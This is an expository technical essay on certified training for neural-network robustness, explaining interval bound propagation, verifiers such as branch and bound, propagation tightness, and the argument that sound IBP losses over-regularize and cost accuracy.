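# Over-regularization in certified training and the case for unsound training losses

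## Certified training, and where its guarantee comes from

Certified training produces neural networks that a computer program can prove are robust to small changes in the input. Most of the research is on image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by changing every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice. The classic method minimizes an upper bound on the worst loss such an attacker could cause. The resulting networks are easy to prove robust, but they make far more mistakes on ordinary images than networks from standard training. Since 2022, the most successful methods have instead trained on an estimate that may be lower than the true worst loss. Two claims usually accompany this change. The first is that the old bound restricted the network more than robustness requires, which is called over-regularization. The second is that training without the bound does not weaken the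 guarantee, because a separate program checks the finished network.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported a puzzling weakness in deep networks, which can generalize well to new images yet fail on images that look identical to ones they get right. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described these inputs, still called adversarial examples, as ordinary examples plus a small, intentionally worst-case perturbation that makes the network give a wrong answer with confidence.

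Proving that a network is robust requires defining exactly what the attacker may do. Usually, the attacker may change each input coordinate by at most a perturbation radius ε, so the allowed inputs form a box around the original input x. A network is robust at x if it gives the correct class at every point in this box. The margin against a rival class is the correct class's score minus the rival's score. Equivalently, then, the network is robust at x if every margin is positive throughout the box.

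### Estimating the worst case from below and from above

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the training problem the form that the field still uses. An inner step looks for the allowed change that raises the loss most, and an outer step adjusts the weights θ to bring that loss down:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x ]

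The quantity in brackets is the worst-case loss. If it is close to zero, no allowed attack can succeed, because no allowed input has a higher loss. Deciding whether a network is robust at a single input is NP-hard, and *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (De Palma, Bunel et al., 2023) points out that finding the exact worst-case loss is just as hard. Practical methods therefore train on a substitute.

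Adversarial training replaces the worst-case loss with a lower bound. Its standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point in the box and computes how the loss changes with each coordinate. It then moves every coordinate a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, returns any coordinate that has left the box to the nearest edge, and repeats. The training loss is the loss at the final point. Because that point is in the box, its loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss, but it may be much lower.

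It is hard to know how far short the search falls. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better. They did not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss, and such points do occur. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten "eight" on which 200 PGD steps with 10 restarts find no error at ε = 0.1, while an exhaustive search finds an allowed change that makes the network answer "two".

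Certified training errs on the high side. For every rival class it computes a number below which the margin cannot fall anywhere in the box, and it then evaluates the loss as though all the margins sat at those lower limits at once. With cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, this gives

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(−mᵢ)),

where mᵢ is the lower limit on the margin against rival i. Cross-entropy only grows as margins shrink, so the result is at least as large as the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues set the three quantities in order: adversarial loss ≤ worst-case loss ≤ verified loss. A training loss guaranteed to be at least as large as the worst-case loss is called sound, and one that may fall below it is unsound.

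### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest way to get a lower limit on the margins is interval bound propagation (IBP), which carries one interval per neuron through the network, layer by layer. Write the intervals entering a layer as a center c and a radius δ for each neuron. A linear layer with weights W and bias b turns them into

new center = Wc + b, new radius = |W|δ,

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The absolute value is there because each incoming neuron might move in whichever direction does the most damage. A ReLU, the activation that passes positive numbers on and sets negative ones to zero, maps an interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. Gowal and colleagues put the cost of the whole calculation at about two ordinary passes through the network, which makes it cheap enough to repeat at every training step. They also merge the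 last linear layer into the margin, so that IBP bounds the difference between two class scores directly. Bounding each score separately and subtracting would give a looser result.

IBP computes a correct interval for each neuron but loses the relation between neurons. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and two hidden units, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, with no activation function. The margin is 3 plus the sum of the hidden units. At the input (0, 0) with ε = 1, x₁ and x₂ each range over [−1, 1].

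The two hidden units add up to 2x₁, since x₂ cancels, and the margin is 3 + 2x₁. The true worst-case margin is 1, at x₁ = −1, so the network is robust.

IBP cannot prove this network robust, even though it is. Both hidden units have center 0 and radius 1 + 1 = 2, so each gets the interval [−2, 2]. The output layer adds the two radii, so the margin gets center 3 and radius 4, and the lower end of its interval, [−1, 7], is negative. The margin could equal −1 only if both hidden units equaled −2 at the same input, but the first does so only at (−1, −1) and the second only at (−1, 1).

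The error carries over into the training loss. With one rival class, the loss at the unperturbed input is ln(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.05. The worst-case loss, which an attack can find here in a single gradient step, is ln(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.31. The IBP loss is ln(1 + e), or about 1.31. Training on the IBP loss would thus penalize the network heavily even though nothing is wrong with it.

The looseness comes from the weights, not from the function they compute. If both hidden units are x₁ instead, the margin is still 3 + 2x₁ at every input, but each hidden radius is now 1, so IBP gives the margin a radius of 2 and returns its exact minimum of 1.

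### Three grades of verifier

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a finished network robust at a given input. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard definitions, under which a verifier is sound if every property it proves holds, and complete if it can prove every property that holds. IBP can serve as a verifier as well as a source of training losses. As a verifier, it is sound but incomplete, so when it fails to prove robustness, as it did above, the network may or may not be robust at that input.

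Linear relaxation, which DeepPoly and CROWN use, is the next step up in precision. It tracks how neurons depend on one another by bounding each one with linear functions of the previous layer. Linear layers need no approximation, and neither does a ReLU that stays on or stays off over the whole box. Only unstable ReLUs, which are on for some inputs in the box and off for others, need approximation. If the input z of such a neuron ranges over [l, u], with l < 0 < u, the line from (l, 0) to (u, u) bounds the output from above, and the line αz bounds it from below, where the verifier can use any slope α between 0 and 1. The verifier starts from the margin and substitutes these bounds backwards, one layer at a time, until only the inputs remain. On the network above, x₂ cancels during the substitution, leaving 3 + 2x₁, and the proof succeeds.

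ReLUs make verification harder. If we add one after each hidden unit and change the margin to 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the two ReLU outputs never sum to more than 2 on the box, so the worst margin is 0.5 and the network is again robust. IBP bounds each output separately by 2, which gives a lower bound on the margin of 2.5 − 4 = −1.5. Linear relaxation bounds each ReLU from above by z/2 + 1, where z is its input. These two bounds add up to x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5, which is tighter than IBP's but still doesn't prove robustness.

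Branch and bound closes the gap by splitting into cases. If x₁ + x₂ is negative or zero, the first ReLU outputs zero, the relaxed bound on the second is at most 2, and the margin is at least 0.5. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the first ReLU passes its input on, but with the second one relaxed, the lower bound on the margin is still −0.5, so the verifier splits that neuron too. The ReLU outputs then sum to 2x₁ in one case and x₁ + x₂ in the other. Neither sum exceeds 2, so the margin is again at least 0.5. Together the cases cover the box, so this bound holds everywhere in it.

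| Lower limit on the margin | Linear example | ReLU example |
|---|---|---|
| True minimum | 1 | 0.5 |
| IBP | −1 | −1.5 |
| Linear relaxation | 1 | −0.5 |
| Branch and bound | 1 | 0.5 |

*Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that splitting a neuron makes it linear within each case, which removes its share of the error, and that whether the method scales depends on which neurons it splits. But the number of cases can double with every unstable ReLU.

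As *Fast and Complete* (2020) observes, branch and bound is sound whenever the bounding method used on each case is sound. It is not automatically complete, even when the search works through every possible split. One difficulty is that simple bound propagation cannot fully use the facts that define a case, such as x₁ + x₂ being positive. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and Xu, 2021) showed how to build those facts into fast bound propagation, and reported speedups of up to a thousandfold over branch and bound with linear programming. The method is part of α,β-CROWN, one of the two verifiers that matter most in this literature. The other, MN-BaB, from Ferrari and colleagues, adds constraints on several neurons jointly so that the search needs fewer splits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues' report on the field's annual competition, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition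 (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), ranked α,β-CROWN first of thirteen tools and found that linear bounds combined with branch and bound still perform best.

### What the accuracy figures measure

Papers on certified training report up to three accuracies. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Adversarial accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried, and certified accuracy is the share at which a verifier has proved it robust. The true share of robust inputs lies between the certified and adversarial accuracies. A better attack lowers the upper bound, and a better verifier, or one given more time, raises the lower bound.

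A complete verifier decides every case only if it has enough time. For one of their benchmarks, Ladner and colleagues describe a current network for the image dataset CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, with 83.54% standard and 66.04% certified accuracy. With 1,000 seconds allowed per input, α,β-CROWN left 658 of the 10,000 test inputs undecided. Those inputs count as failures, although the network may be robust at some of them.

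The usual test settings have changed little over the years. Most papers train CNN7, a seven-layer convolutional network that *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) calls the de facto standard. The datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits) at radii of 0.1 and 0.3, CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes) at 2/255 and 8/255, and TinyImageNet (slightly larger photographs in 200 classes) at 1/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a radius of 8/255 lets the attacker change each color value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) compares the main methods in these settings on equal terms, with all of them implemented in one library, tuned systematically and checked by the same verifier.

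Their figures for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 show how much standard, adversarial and certified accuracy can differ. Standard training reaches 91.27% standard accuracy. PGD training reaches 88.67% standard and 72.41% adversarial accuracy, but its certified accuracy is about zero, since MN-BaB could not certify any of the first ten test images within 1,000 seconds each. IBP training reaches 67.49% standard, 56.10% adversarial and 55.99% certified accuracy. The IBP network's true robust accuracy lies between the last two figures, so we know it almost exactly. The PGD network may well be more robust, but nobody can prove it, because its true robust accuracy could lie anywhere between about zero and 72.41%.

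### Which program supplies the guarantee

A certificate of robustness is a statement that, for a network with fixed weights, a given input and a given radius, every margin stays positive throughout the box. Its validity does not depend on how the weights were obtained, so a sound verifier's proof is equally valid for a network trained with PGD, one trained with IBP, or one with random weights.

A sound loss can sometimes certify robustness at a training image. When the IBP loss there falls below ln 2, about 0.69, the sum of the exponentials in the formula is below 1, so every lower limit mᵢ is positive and the calculation proves that the network is robust at that image with its current weights. In the linear example, the IBP loss of 1.31 is above this threshold, although the true worst-case loss of 0.31 is below it. But the next training step changes the weights, and certified accuracy is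 measured on test images that the network never trained on. The proof for those images comes from running a verifier on the finished network, even if that verifier is IBP again and so uses the same method as the training loss.

The practice goes back to the beginning of IBP training. Gowal and colleagues certified their networks with an exact solver based on mixed-integer programming, gave it ten minutes per image, and used a looser method when time ran out. Their training loss was not strictly sound either. They minimized a weighted sum of the loss at the unperturbed input and the IBP loss, and found that a final weight of one half on each worked well. The IBP loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the weighted sum may not be, because the loss at the unperturbed input lowers it. On a network where IBP is exact, the sum will normally be below the worst-case loss. Nobody took this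 to cast doubt on the certificates, and they were right not to, because the certificates came from the verification methods rather than the training loss.

The vocabulary can still mislead readers about which guarantee is lost. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) divides the field into sound methods and unsound ones that "give up this guarantee to have a more precise approximation". Here, "this guarantee" means that the loss bounds the worst case. The paper itself builds on an unsound loss and reports certified robustness, which is consistent because a verifier certifies the trained network.

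A certificate depends on the soundness of the verifier, and verifiers are software that can have bugs. The verifier competition run by Ladner and colleagues deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. In 2026, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances, gave one. One of the competition's test sets hides counterexamples that attacks rarely find, in order to catch verifiers that "prove" false statements. Many verifiers also reason about exact real numbers, while the network runs in rounded computer arithmetic, so a verdict very close to the boundary may depend on the machine. These weaknesses affect all certificates, whatever loss was used to train the network.

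### The argument for unsound losses

Because the loss is separate from the certificate, an unsound loss is permissible. Showing that an unsound loss is better requires a further argument, which the literature makes roughly as follows.

1. Interval bounds are loose. On an ordinary network, the box that IBP computes is much wider than the range of outputs the network can actually produce. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure this by propagation tightness, the width of the best possible output box divided by the width of the IBP box. In the linear example it is 4/8, or one half.
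2. Training on interval bounds forces them to become tight. The optimizer can lower the IBP loss by moving the weights to where IBP overshoots less, and Gowal and colleagues saw their networks adapt in this way.
3. Forced tightness costs accuracy. In the linear example, switching to the hidden units x₁ and x₁ made IBP exact for free. The claim is that a real network cannot do this for all its outputs at once, and has to give up functions it needs for classifying well. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, put it in these terms: large approximation errors "lead to over-regularization and thus poor accuracy".
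4. A strong verifier does not need that tightness. Linear relaxation and branch and bound can prove robustness where IBP fails, as they did in both examples above.
5. So the training loss need not be sound. It only has to steer the network to weights that are robust and that the final verifier can handle. Müller and colleagues propagate a small box around an adversarial example in place of the full one (a method called SABR). De Palma and colleagues mix the IBP loss with the loss from an attack (MTL-IBP). Neither loss is guaranteed to reach the worst case.

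The claim about strong verifiers holds only to a degree. Ferrari and colleagues, who built one, warn that branch and bound becomes less effective on larger networks and on networks not trained for certification, because the number of unstable ReLUs grows and each split achieves less. The PGD networks in CTBench are an extreme case, trained with an unsound loss that uses no interval bounds, and MN-BaB could not certify them. The loss must still encourage verifiability, and how much depends on the verifier, the time allowed and the perturbation radius.

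The argument that the training loss should be unsound also has a gap. Its premises are that interval bounds are loose and that the pressure to remove this looseness reduces accuracy. A loss built on tighter bounds, such as those from linear relaxation, could avoid much of this problem and still be sound. The argument therefore needs a reason why training on tighter sound bounds is not the better remedy.

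## Propagation tightness: how far interval bounds overshoot

The case for unsound losses starts from the claim that interval bounds are loose, and propagation tightness measures how loose. It compares the optimal box, which is the smallest one that contains every output the network can produce from inputs within the perturbation radius, with the layer-wise box, which IBP computes. For each output dimension, tightness (τ) is the width of the optimal box divided by the width of the layer-wise box. It cannot exceed 1, because the layer-wise box also contains every output the network can produce from those inputs.

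Knowing the optimal box would settle whether a network is robust. If the outputs are the margins, each lower end of the box is a margin that some allowed input produces. Mao and colleagues prove that the network is therefore robust exactly when all the lower ends are positive.

With more than two classes, the training loss can overshoot even where IBP is exact, because it combines lower bounds on the margins that may come from different inputs. Suppose there are two rival classes, with margins 1 + x and 1 − x, and x ranges over [−1, 1]. Each margin can fall to 0, so the loss computed from the optimal box is ln 3, or about 1.10. But no single input brings both margins to 0, and the worst-case loss is about 0.76.

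### Lost cancellation in linear networks

Both boxes have simple formulas in a deep linear network, which is a stack of linear layers with no activation functions. The IBP rule for a linear layer, which turns radii δ into |W|δ, is optimal for a single layer, since the input coordinates can move independently. IBP applies the rule once per layer. But a stack of linear layers computes the same function as one layer whose weights are the product of all the matrices, so applying the rule once to that product gives the optimal box. For L layers with weights W₁ to W_L, and ε as the radius of every input coordinate,

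optimal radius = |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε

layer-wise radius = |W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε.

Both boxes are centered on the network's output at the unperturbed input, so they differ only in width. In a two-layer network, input j reaches output i along one path through each hidden unit k, and the weight of that path is the product of its two connections, (W₂)ᵢₖ(W₁)ₖⱼ. The optimal radius is computed by summing the path weights and then taking the absolute value, so paths with opposite signs cancel. IBP takes the absolute value of each path weight before summing, which prevents this cancellation and can make its box wider.

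In the linear example from the previous section, the two paths from x₂ to the margin have weights 1 and −1. These cancel, but IBP adds their absolute values and gets 2. In the rewritten version, where both hidden units are x₁, no paths cancel.

| | Original network | Rewritten network |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of W₁ | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1, 0) and (1, 0) |
| W₂ | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| W₂W₁ | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
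| \|W₂\|\|W₁\| | (2, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Optimal radius at ε = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| IBP radius at ε = 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Tightness | 0.5 | 1 |

Tightness improves only if the path weights change, so rescaling the hidden units would not have helped. Doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves every path weight unchanged, and so does flipping the signs on both sides.

### When interval bounds are exact

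Mao and colleagues call a network propagation invariant if the layer-wise and optimal boxes coincide for every input box. Non-negative weights ensure this in a linear network, because each weight then equals its absolute value. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) explains that IBP in that case simply evaluates each layer at the lower and upper ends of its interval.

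The exact condition for two linear layers is weaker. For each input-output pair, all nonzero paths must have the same sign. This follows from the triangle inequality, since the absolute value of a sum equals the sum of the absolute values only when no two terms have opposite signs. The condition extends to deeper networks but becomes harder to meet, because with L layers and w units in each hidden layer, w^(L−1) paths join each input to each output.

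The condition constrains the signs of the overall map W₂W₁. For any two inputs and two outputs, if none of the weights joining them to the hidden units is zero, the signs of any three of the four corresponding entries of W₂W₁ determine the sign of the fourth. To see why, consider the four paths that link these inputs to these outputs through one hidden unit. The product of their path weights contains each of the four connection weights twice, so it is a square and must be positive. If the network is propagation invariant, each entry of W₂W₁ has the same sign as its paths, so the product of the four entries is positive too.

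In a d × d matrix, this means that the signs of one row and one column determine all the others, so only 2d − 1 of the d² signs are free. For ten inputs and ten outputs, that is 19 of 100, which leaves about 500,000 sign patterns out of roughly 10³⁰. Any two outputs must respond in the same direction to every input or in opposite directions to every input. If one pixel raises the scores for both "cat" and "dog", every other pixel must also move the two scores in the same direction.

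For a linear network with no zero weights to be invariant, every hidden unit must have the same pattern of signs on its incoming weights, or the exact reverse of that pattern. Flipping the signs of some inputs, hidden units and outputs then makes every weight in the network positive. Mao and colleagues are right that invariance does not require non-negative weights, but an invariant linear network without zero weights can differ from a positive one only by these sign flips.

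### What the sign theorem leaves open

Without the assumption that the weights are nonzero, a network can break the sign rule and still have tightness 1. For example, the map with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) breaks the rule because it has one negative entry. If the first layer is the identity matrix and the second layer is the map itself, only one path joins each input to each output, so nothing can cancel. Both radii equal |W₂|ε, and tightness is 1.

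The same construction works for every linear map and every pattern of signs, provided there are at least as many hidden units as inputs. If the second layer is the identity, having as many hidden units as outputs is enough. Propagation invariance therefore restricts how the weights of a sufficiently wide linear network can be arranged, but not which functions the network can compute.

The weights also don't have to be exactly zero to get most of the benefit. If the zeros in the identity matrix are replaced with 0.01, every weight is nonzero, so the theorem applies and the network cannot be propagation invariant. Its tightness is still 1 for the first output and 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98, for the second. The theorem rules out perfect tightness for this sign pattern, but tightness can be arbitrarily close to 1.

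Mao and colleagues conclude that propagation invariance implies "extreme regularization". Their main text states the count of 2d − 1 without a condition, but the corollary behind it assumes that every entry of both weight matrices and of their product is nonzero. They also formalized all their proofs in Lean, which lets a computer check them, so the theorem is reliable and the only question is how widely it applies. Their conclusion is justified for linear networks with dense weights but not for linear networks in general, because a network can also become tight when its signals follow separate paths.

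Keeping paths separate can limit what a ReLU network computes. For example, a ReLU layer that copies pixel values preserves tightness but adds nothing to what the network can compute, because pixel values are never negative and the ReLU leaves them unchanged.

Sign agreement also restricts what a two-layer ReLU network can compute. If, for each input and output, all paths between them have the same sign, IBP is still exact, because one corner of the input box moves every hidden unit in the direction that raises a given output. But each output can then only rise or only fall as a given pixel brightens, so brightening that pixel could not raise the "cat" score in one image and lower it in another.

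*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) uses the same test on path signs to recognize monotonic networks, whose outputs never fall as chosen inputs rise. The networks it trains often fail the test even though they are monotonic, so requiring the signs to agree is more restrictive than requiring monotonicity. A ReLU network can avoid some of this restriction because a neuron that is off over the whole box contributes no path, and different images can switch on different paths. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much accuracy a real network loses by becoming tight.

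### Tightness before training

Networks start training with random weights, and on these IBP is very loose. Mao and colleagues calculate the tightness of a two-layer linear network whose weights are independent Gaussian values with mean zero. The path weights between an input and an output are then equally likely to be positive or negative. If there are n hidden units, the sum of the absolute path weights grows in proportion to n. Most of the sum with signs cancels, and its typical size grows only in proportion to √n. The exact ratio of the expected radii is

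τ(n) = √π Γ((n + 1)/2) / (n Γ(n/2)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For large n this is close to √(π/(2n)). The formula gives 0.785 for two hidden units, 0.387 for ten, 0.125 for 100 and 0.056 for 500, which is the width of the second-to-last layer of CNN7. At a width of 500, the IBP box is about 18 times as wide as it should be.

The error compounds with depth. Applying the two-layer result to each pair of layers shows that the tightness of an L-layer network is at most τ(n)^⌊L/2⌋, where n is the smallest hidden width. For six layers of width 500, this limit is 0.056³, or about 0.00018, so the IBP box is more than 5,000 times too wide.

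*Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) proves that this exponential growth occurs not only with Gaussian weights but also when the layers are orthogonal maps, which preserve all distances, even if the optimal box does not grow. The paper relates the growth to the wrapping effect, known from the study of dynamical systems, in which enclosing a set in a new box adds error at every step. For example, when a square is rotated by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square. Eight such rotations return the square to where it started, but IBP, which draws a new box after each rotation, ends with a box 16 times as wide as the square.

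### Tightness and box size

Scaling all the weights of a layer by the same factor scales both boxes equally, so their ratio stays the same and the variance of the random weights drops out of the formula for τ(n). Earlier work used "tightness" for the width of the IBP box itself, which does depend on the scale of the weights. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) tracked the factor by which each layer multiplies the expected width, and aimed to keep it near 1. They found that under a common default initialization, this factor is √n/4 for a layer with n incoming connections per neuron. One of their fully connected layers had 32,768 incoming connections per neuron, which gives a factor of about 45.

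To fix this, they drew the initial weights from a Gaussian with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the expected factor exactly 1. This stops the IBP box from exploding and allows a much shorter warm-up, the phase in which the perturbation radius gradually rises to its target. It does not make the IBP box tighter relative to the optimal box. If the IBP box keeps a constant width while tightness falls with depth, the optimal box must be shrinking. On networks with this initialization, Mao and colleagues found that increasing depth or width barely changed the IBP loss but reduced tightness by orders of magnitude.

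Tightness measures the interval method's error relative to the optimal box, but certification also depends on the size of the box, because IBP certifies a network only if the lower limit of each margin is positive. Dividing the first-layer weights of the linear example by ten, while keeping the constant 3 in the margin, changes the margin to 3 + 0.2x₁ and reduces the IBP radius from 4 to 0.4. IBP then proves the network robust, although its tightness is still 0.5. Conversely, a margin of 1 + 2x₁ computed from two copies of x₁ has a tightness of 1, but it falls to −1 within the box, so the network is not robust.

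### Why trained networks benefit from width

Mao and colleagues use a theorem about compression to argue that wider networks suit IBP better after training, even though wider random layers have looser bounds. Image data often vary in far fewer directions than there are pixels. Suppose the data lie in a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. A linear layer with k units can encode a point's position in the subspace as k numbers, and a second layer can reconstruct the point from them exactly.

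The reconstruction returns every data point exactly but widens boxes. The theorem assumes that the subspace has a random orientation, so each of the k units mixes all d coordinates. In IBP's layer-wise calculation, each unit then adds about 2/π times the original radius to each reconstructed coordinate. These contributions never cancel, so the radius grows by a factor of about 0.64k. The optimal box also grows, by a factor of about 0.8√k when d is much larger than k. With k = 100, the optimal box is about 8 times as wide as the original, and the IBP box is about 64 times as wide.

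If the layer has d units, the network can avoid this by giving each coordinate its own unit, which is the identity construction again. Width makes tightness worse when the weights are random because it adds paths that cancel, but after training it can improve tightness because the network has enough units to keep signals separate.

The random orientation matters because if the data varied only along k of the original coordinate axes, k units could copy those coordinates and the boxes would not grow. The theorem also concerns linear reconstruction, which a classifier does not have to perform, so it makes the advantage of width plausible but cannot establish it.

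Training experiments mostly support the prediction. Mao and colleagues used IBP to train fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST at ε = 0.1. Widening the layers from 100 to 400 neurons raised certified accuracy from 67.71% to 79.89%. The gains on CNN7, which is already wide, were much smaller. Doubling its width raised IBP's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 55.85% to 56.18%. Mao and colleagues report that the improvement holds in all settings, but at 8/255 IBP's certified accuracy fell from 34.17% to 33.98%. Adding layers helped less consistently. In networks of 3 to 13 layers, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven.

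### Extending the measure to ReLU networks

Tightness is harder to measure for ReLU networks because computing their optimal box is intractable. Mao and colleagues therefore consider very small boxes. Unless some neuron's input is exactly zero, a small enough change to an image leaves every ReLU on or off as it was, so the network is linear within that small region. Local tightness is the tightness of this linear network, found by deleting the neurons that are off and applying the two radius formulas to the rest. It equals the rate at which the optimal box starts to grow as ε rises from zero, divided by the corresponding rate for the IBP box.

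Local tightness depends on the input. In the ReLU example from the previous section, the margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At the input (0.5, 0), both neurons are on, the two paths from x₂ cancel, and local tightness is 0.5. At (0, 0.5), only the first neuron is on, so nothing cancels and local tightness is 1.

A larger box may include inputs that activate other neurons, and local tightness does not reflect their effect. For a box of radius 1 around (0, 0.5), the true margin ranges over an interval of width 2.5, while the IBP interval has width 4, so the real tightness is 0.625, below the local value of 1.

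With random weights, the tightness of a ReLU network is about √2 (1.414) times that of a linear network of the same width. About half the ReLU network's neurons are off at any given input, so it behaves like a linear network of half the width, and tightness is proportional to 1/√n for width n. Mao and colleagues prove that the ratio approaches √2 as the width grows. In simulations on MNIST, they measured 1.417 for a fully connected network and 1.423 for a convolutional one, even though convolutional layers do not fully meet the theorem's assumptions.

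For trained networks, they compared local tightness with exact values from mixed-integer linear programming, which encodes each unstable ReLU as a choice between on and off. The test networks had only three layers because exact calculation requires so much computation. On MNIST, with networks trained at ε = 0.05, the average error was at most 0.5% for boxes up to the training radius and reached 2.2% at a radius of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, the average error stayed below 0.3% for a PGD-trained network, while local tightness was consistently about 1.2% too high for an IBP-trained network.

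These checks do not reach the largest radii in common use. Mao and colleagues say the CIFAR-10 comparison extends past 8/255, but the radius they give is 0.01, or about 2.6/255. On MNIST, they report errors for radii up to 0.1, while the harder standard setting is 0.3. To justify using the measure more widely, they point out that typically only about 1% of neurons are unstable for the networks and radii considered in the literature. Errors of a few percent would matter little anyway, since the local tightness of the trained networks they compare ranges from about 0.001 to nearly 1.

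## How training on interval bounds costs accuracy

Interval bounds are very loose on a random network but can be almost exact on one trained with the IBP loss. Training must therefore change the weights a great deal, and according to the over-regularization argument, this change lowers accuracy. Müller and colleagues explain the drop by splitting the IBP loss into an accuracy term and a robustness term.

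### Two terms in one loss

For each rival class i, IBP returns an interval for the margin. Write cᵢ for the center of this interval and rᵢ for its radius. The lower limit on the margin is then cᵢ − rᵢ, and the IBP loss becomes

L = ln(1 + Σ exp(rᵢ − cᵢ)).

The center cᵢ is close to the network's margin at the unperturbed image, because IBP propagates the center of a box exactly except at unstable ReLUs, which are rare in IBP-trained networks. For example, a ReLU maps the interval [−1, 3], whose center is 1, to [0, 3], whose center is 1.5. The center margin therefore reflects accuracy, and the radius is the amount IBP subtracts from it to account for the attacker.

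If IBP cannot certify an image, the largest value of rᵢ − cᵢ dominates the loss. The loss exceeds this value by at most ln n for n classes, or about 2.3 for ten classes. Since the loss depends only on the difference rᵢ − cᵢ, cutting the radius by 1 lowers it as much as raising the center margin by 1. Gradient descent will therefore reduce the center margin whenever doing so reduces the radius by more.

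IBP training continues to penalize the radius long after the network classifies the image well. With one rival class, a center margin of 10 and a radius of 12, the ordinary loss is about 0.00005, so standard training would barely change the weights. The IBP loss is 2.13, and reducing the radius by 1 would lower it by 0.81.

Some of this pressure is justified, because a robust network can't depend on features that a small perturbation can erase, even if they help on ordinary images. The true worst-case loss would also penalize their use. Over-regularization comes from the part of the radius that no attack can reach.

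A variant of the linear example from the first section isolates that part. The hidden units are again x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂. The margin is the first unit plus b times the second, the input is (2, 1), and ε = 1. Training can change only b, which starts at 1.

| | b = 1 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at the input | 4 | 3 |
| True worst-case margin | 2 | 1 |
| IBP's lower limit | 0 | 1 |
| Tightness | 0.5 | 1 |

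Moving b from 1 to 0 lowers the IBP loss from 0.69 to 0.31, so gradient descent removes the second unit. But the true worst-case loss rises from 0.13 to 0.31, and the ordinary loss also rises. Removing the unit makes the interval bounds perfectly tight but reduces the margin both at the input and in the worst case.

Training on the IBP loss could avoid this sacrifice if it could also change the first layer. It could then turn both hidden units into x₁, and IBP's lower bound would be 2. The example shows that gradient descent on the IBP loss can remove something useful, but not how often this happens in real networks.

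### How the radius grows

The radius term has such influence because IBP boxes grow quickly as they pass through a network. Müller and colleagues define a layer's growth rate as its average output radius divided by its input radius. The rates of successive layers multiply, so the boxes grow exponentially with depth.

In a linear layer, the box's growth rate at each neuron is the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's incoming weights, regardless of the size of the box. In a PGD-trained CNN7, the layer averages range from 4.6 in the first layer to 40 in the last. IBP training reduces the averages in the first two layers to 0.64 and 2.5 but raises the last layer's average to 97. The seven IBP averages still multiply to about 19 million. IBP could not certify images if boxes grew that much, so the ReLU layers must remove most of the width.

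The growth rate of a ReLU layer depends on the size of the box. Shi and colleagues assumed in their analysis of untrained networks that the centers of the incoming intervals are distributed symmetrically around zero, which makes the rate exactly one half for every box size. Müller and colleagues found more negative than positive centers in trained networks. The growth rate for a very small box is then the share of neurons that are on, because those neurons pass the radius on unchanged and the others block it. For a very large box, nearly every neuron is unstable and passes on about half of the radius.

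Between these extremes, the average output radius grows faster than linearly in the input radius δ. Müller and colleagues prove this assuming that, at every distance from zero, negative centers are more common than positive ones. They differentiate the average output radius twice with respect to δ and get half the difference between the density of centers at −δ and the density at +δ, which is positive by assumption.

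Suppose 26% of the centers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 74% between −1 and 0. For an input radius δ up to 1, the average output radius is 0.26δ + 0.12δ². Raising δ from 0.1 to 1 increases it from 0.027 to 0.38, so making the input box 10 times as wide makes the output box about 14 times as wide on average. The next ReLU layer can increase the ratio again.

Measurements on trained networks agree only partly with this account. In IBP-trained networks, Müller and colleagues saw the IBP loss rise roughly exponentially with box size, faster than the theorem predicts. In a PGD-trained network, it rose only slightly faster than linearly. They attribute this to the many unstable neurons, which already pass on about half of the radius.

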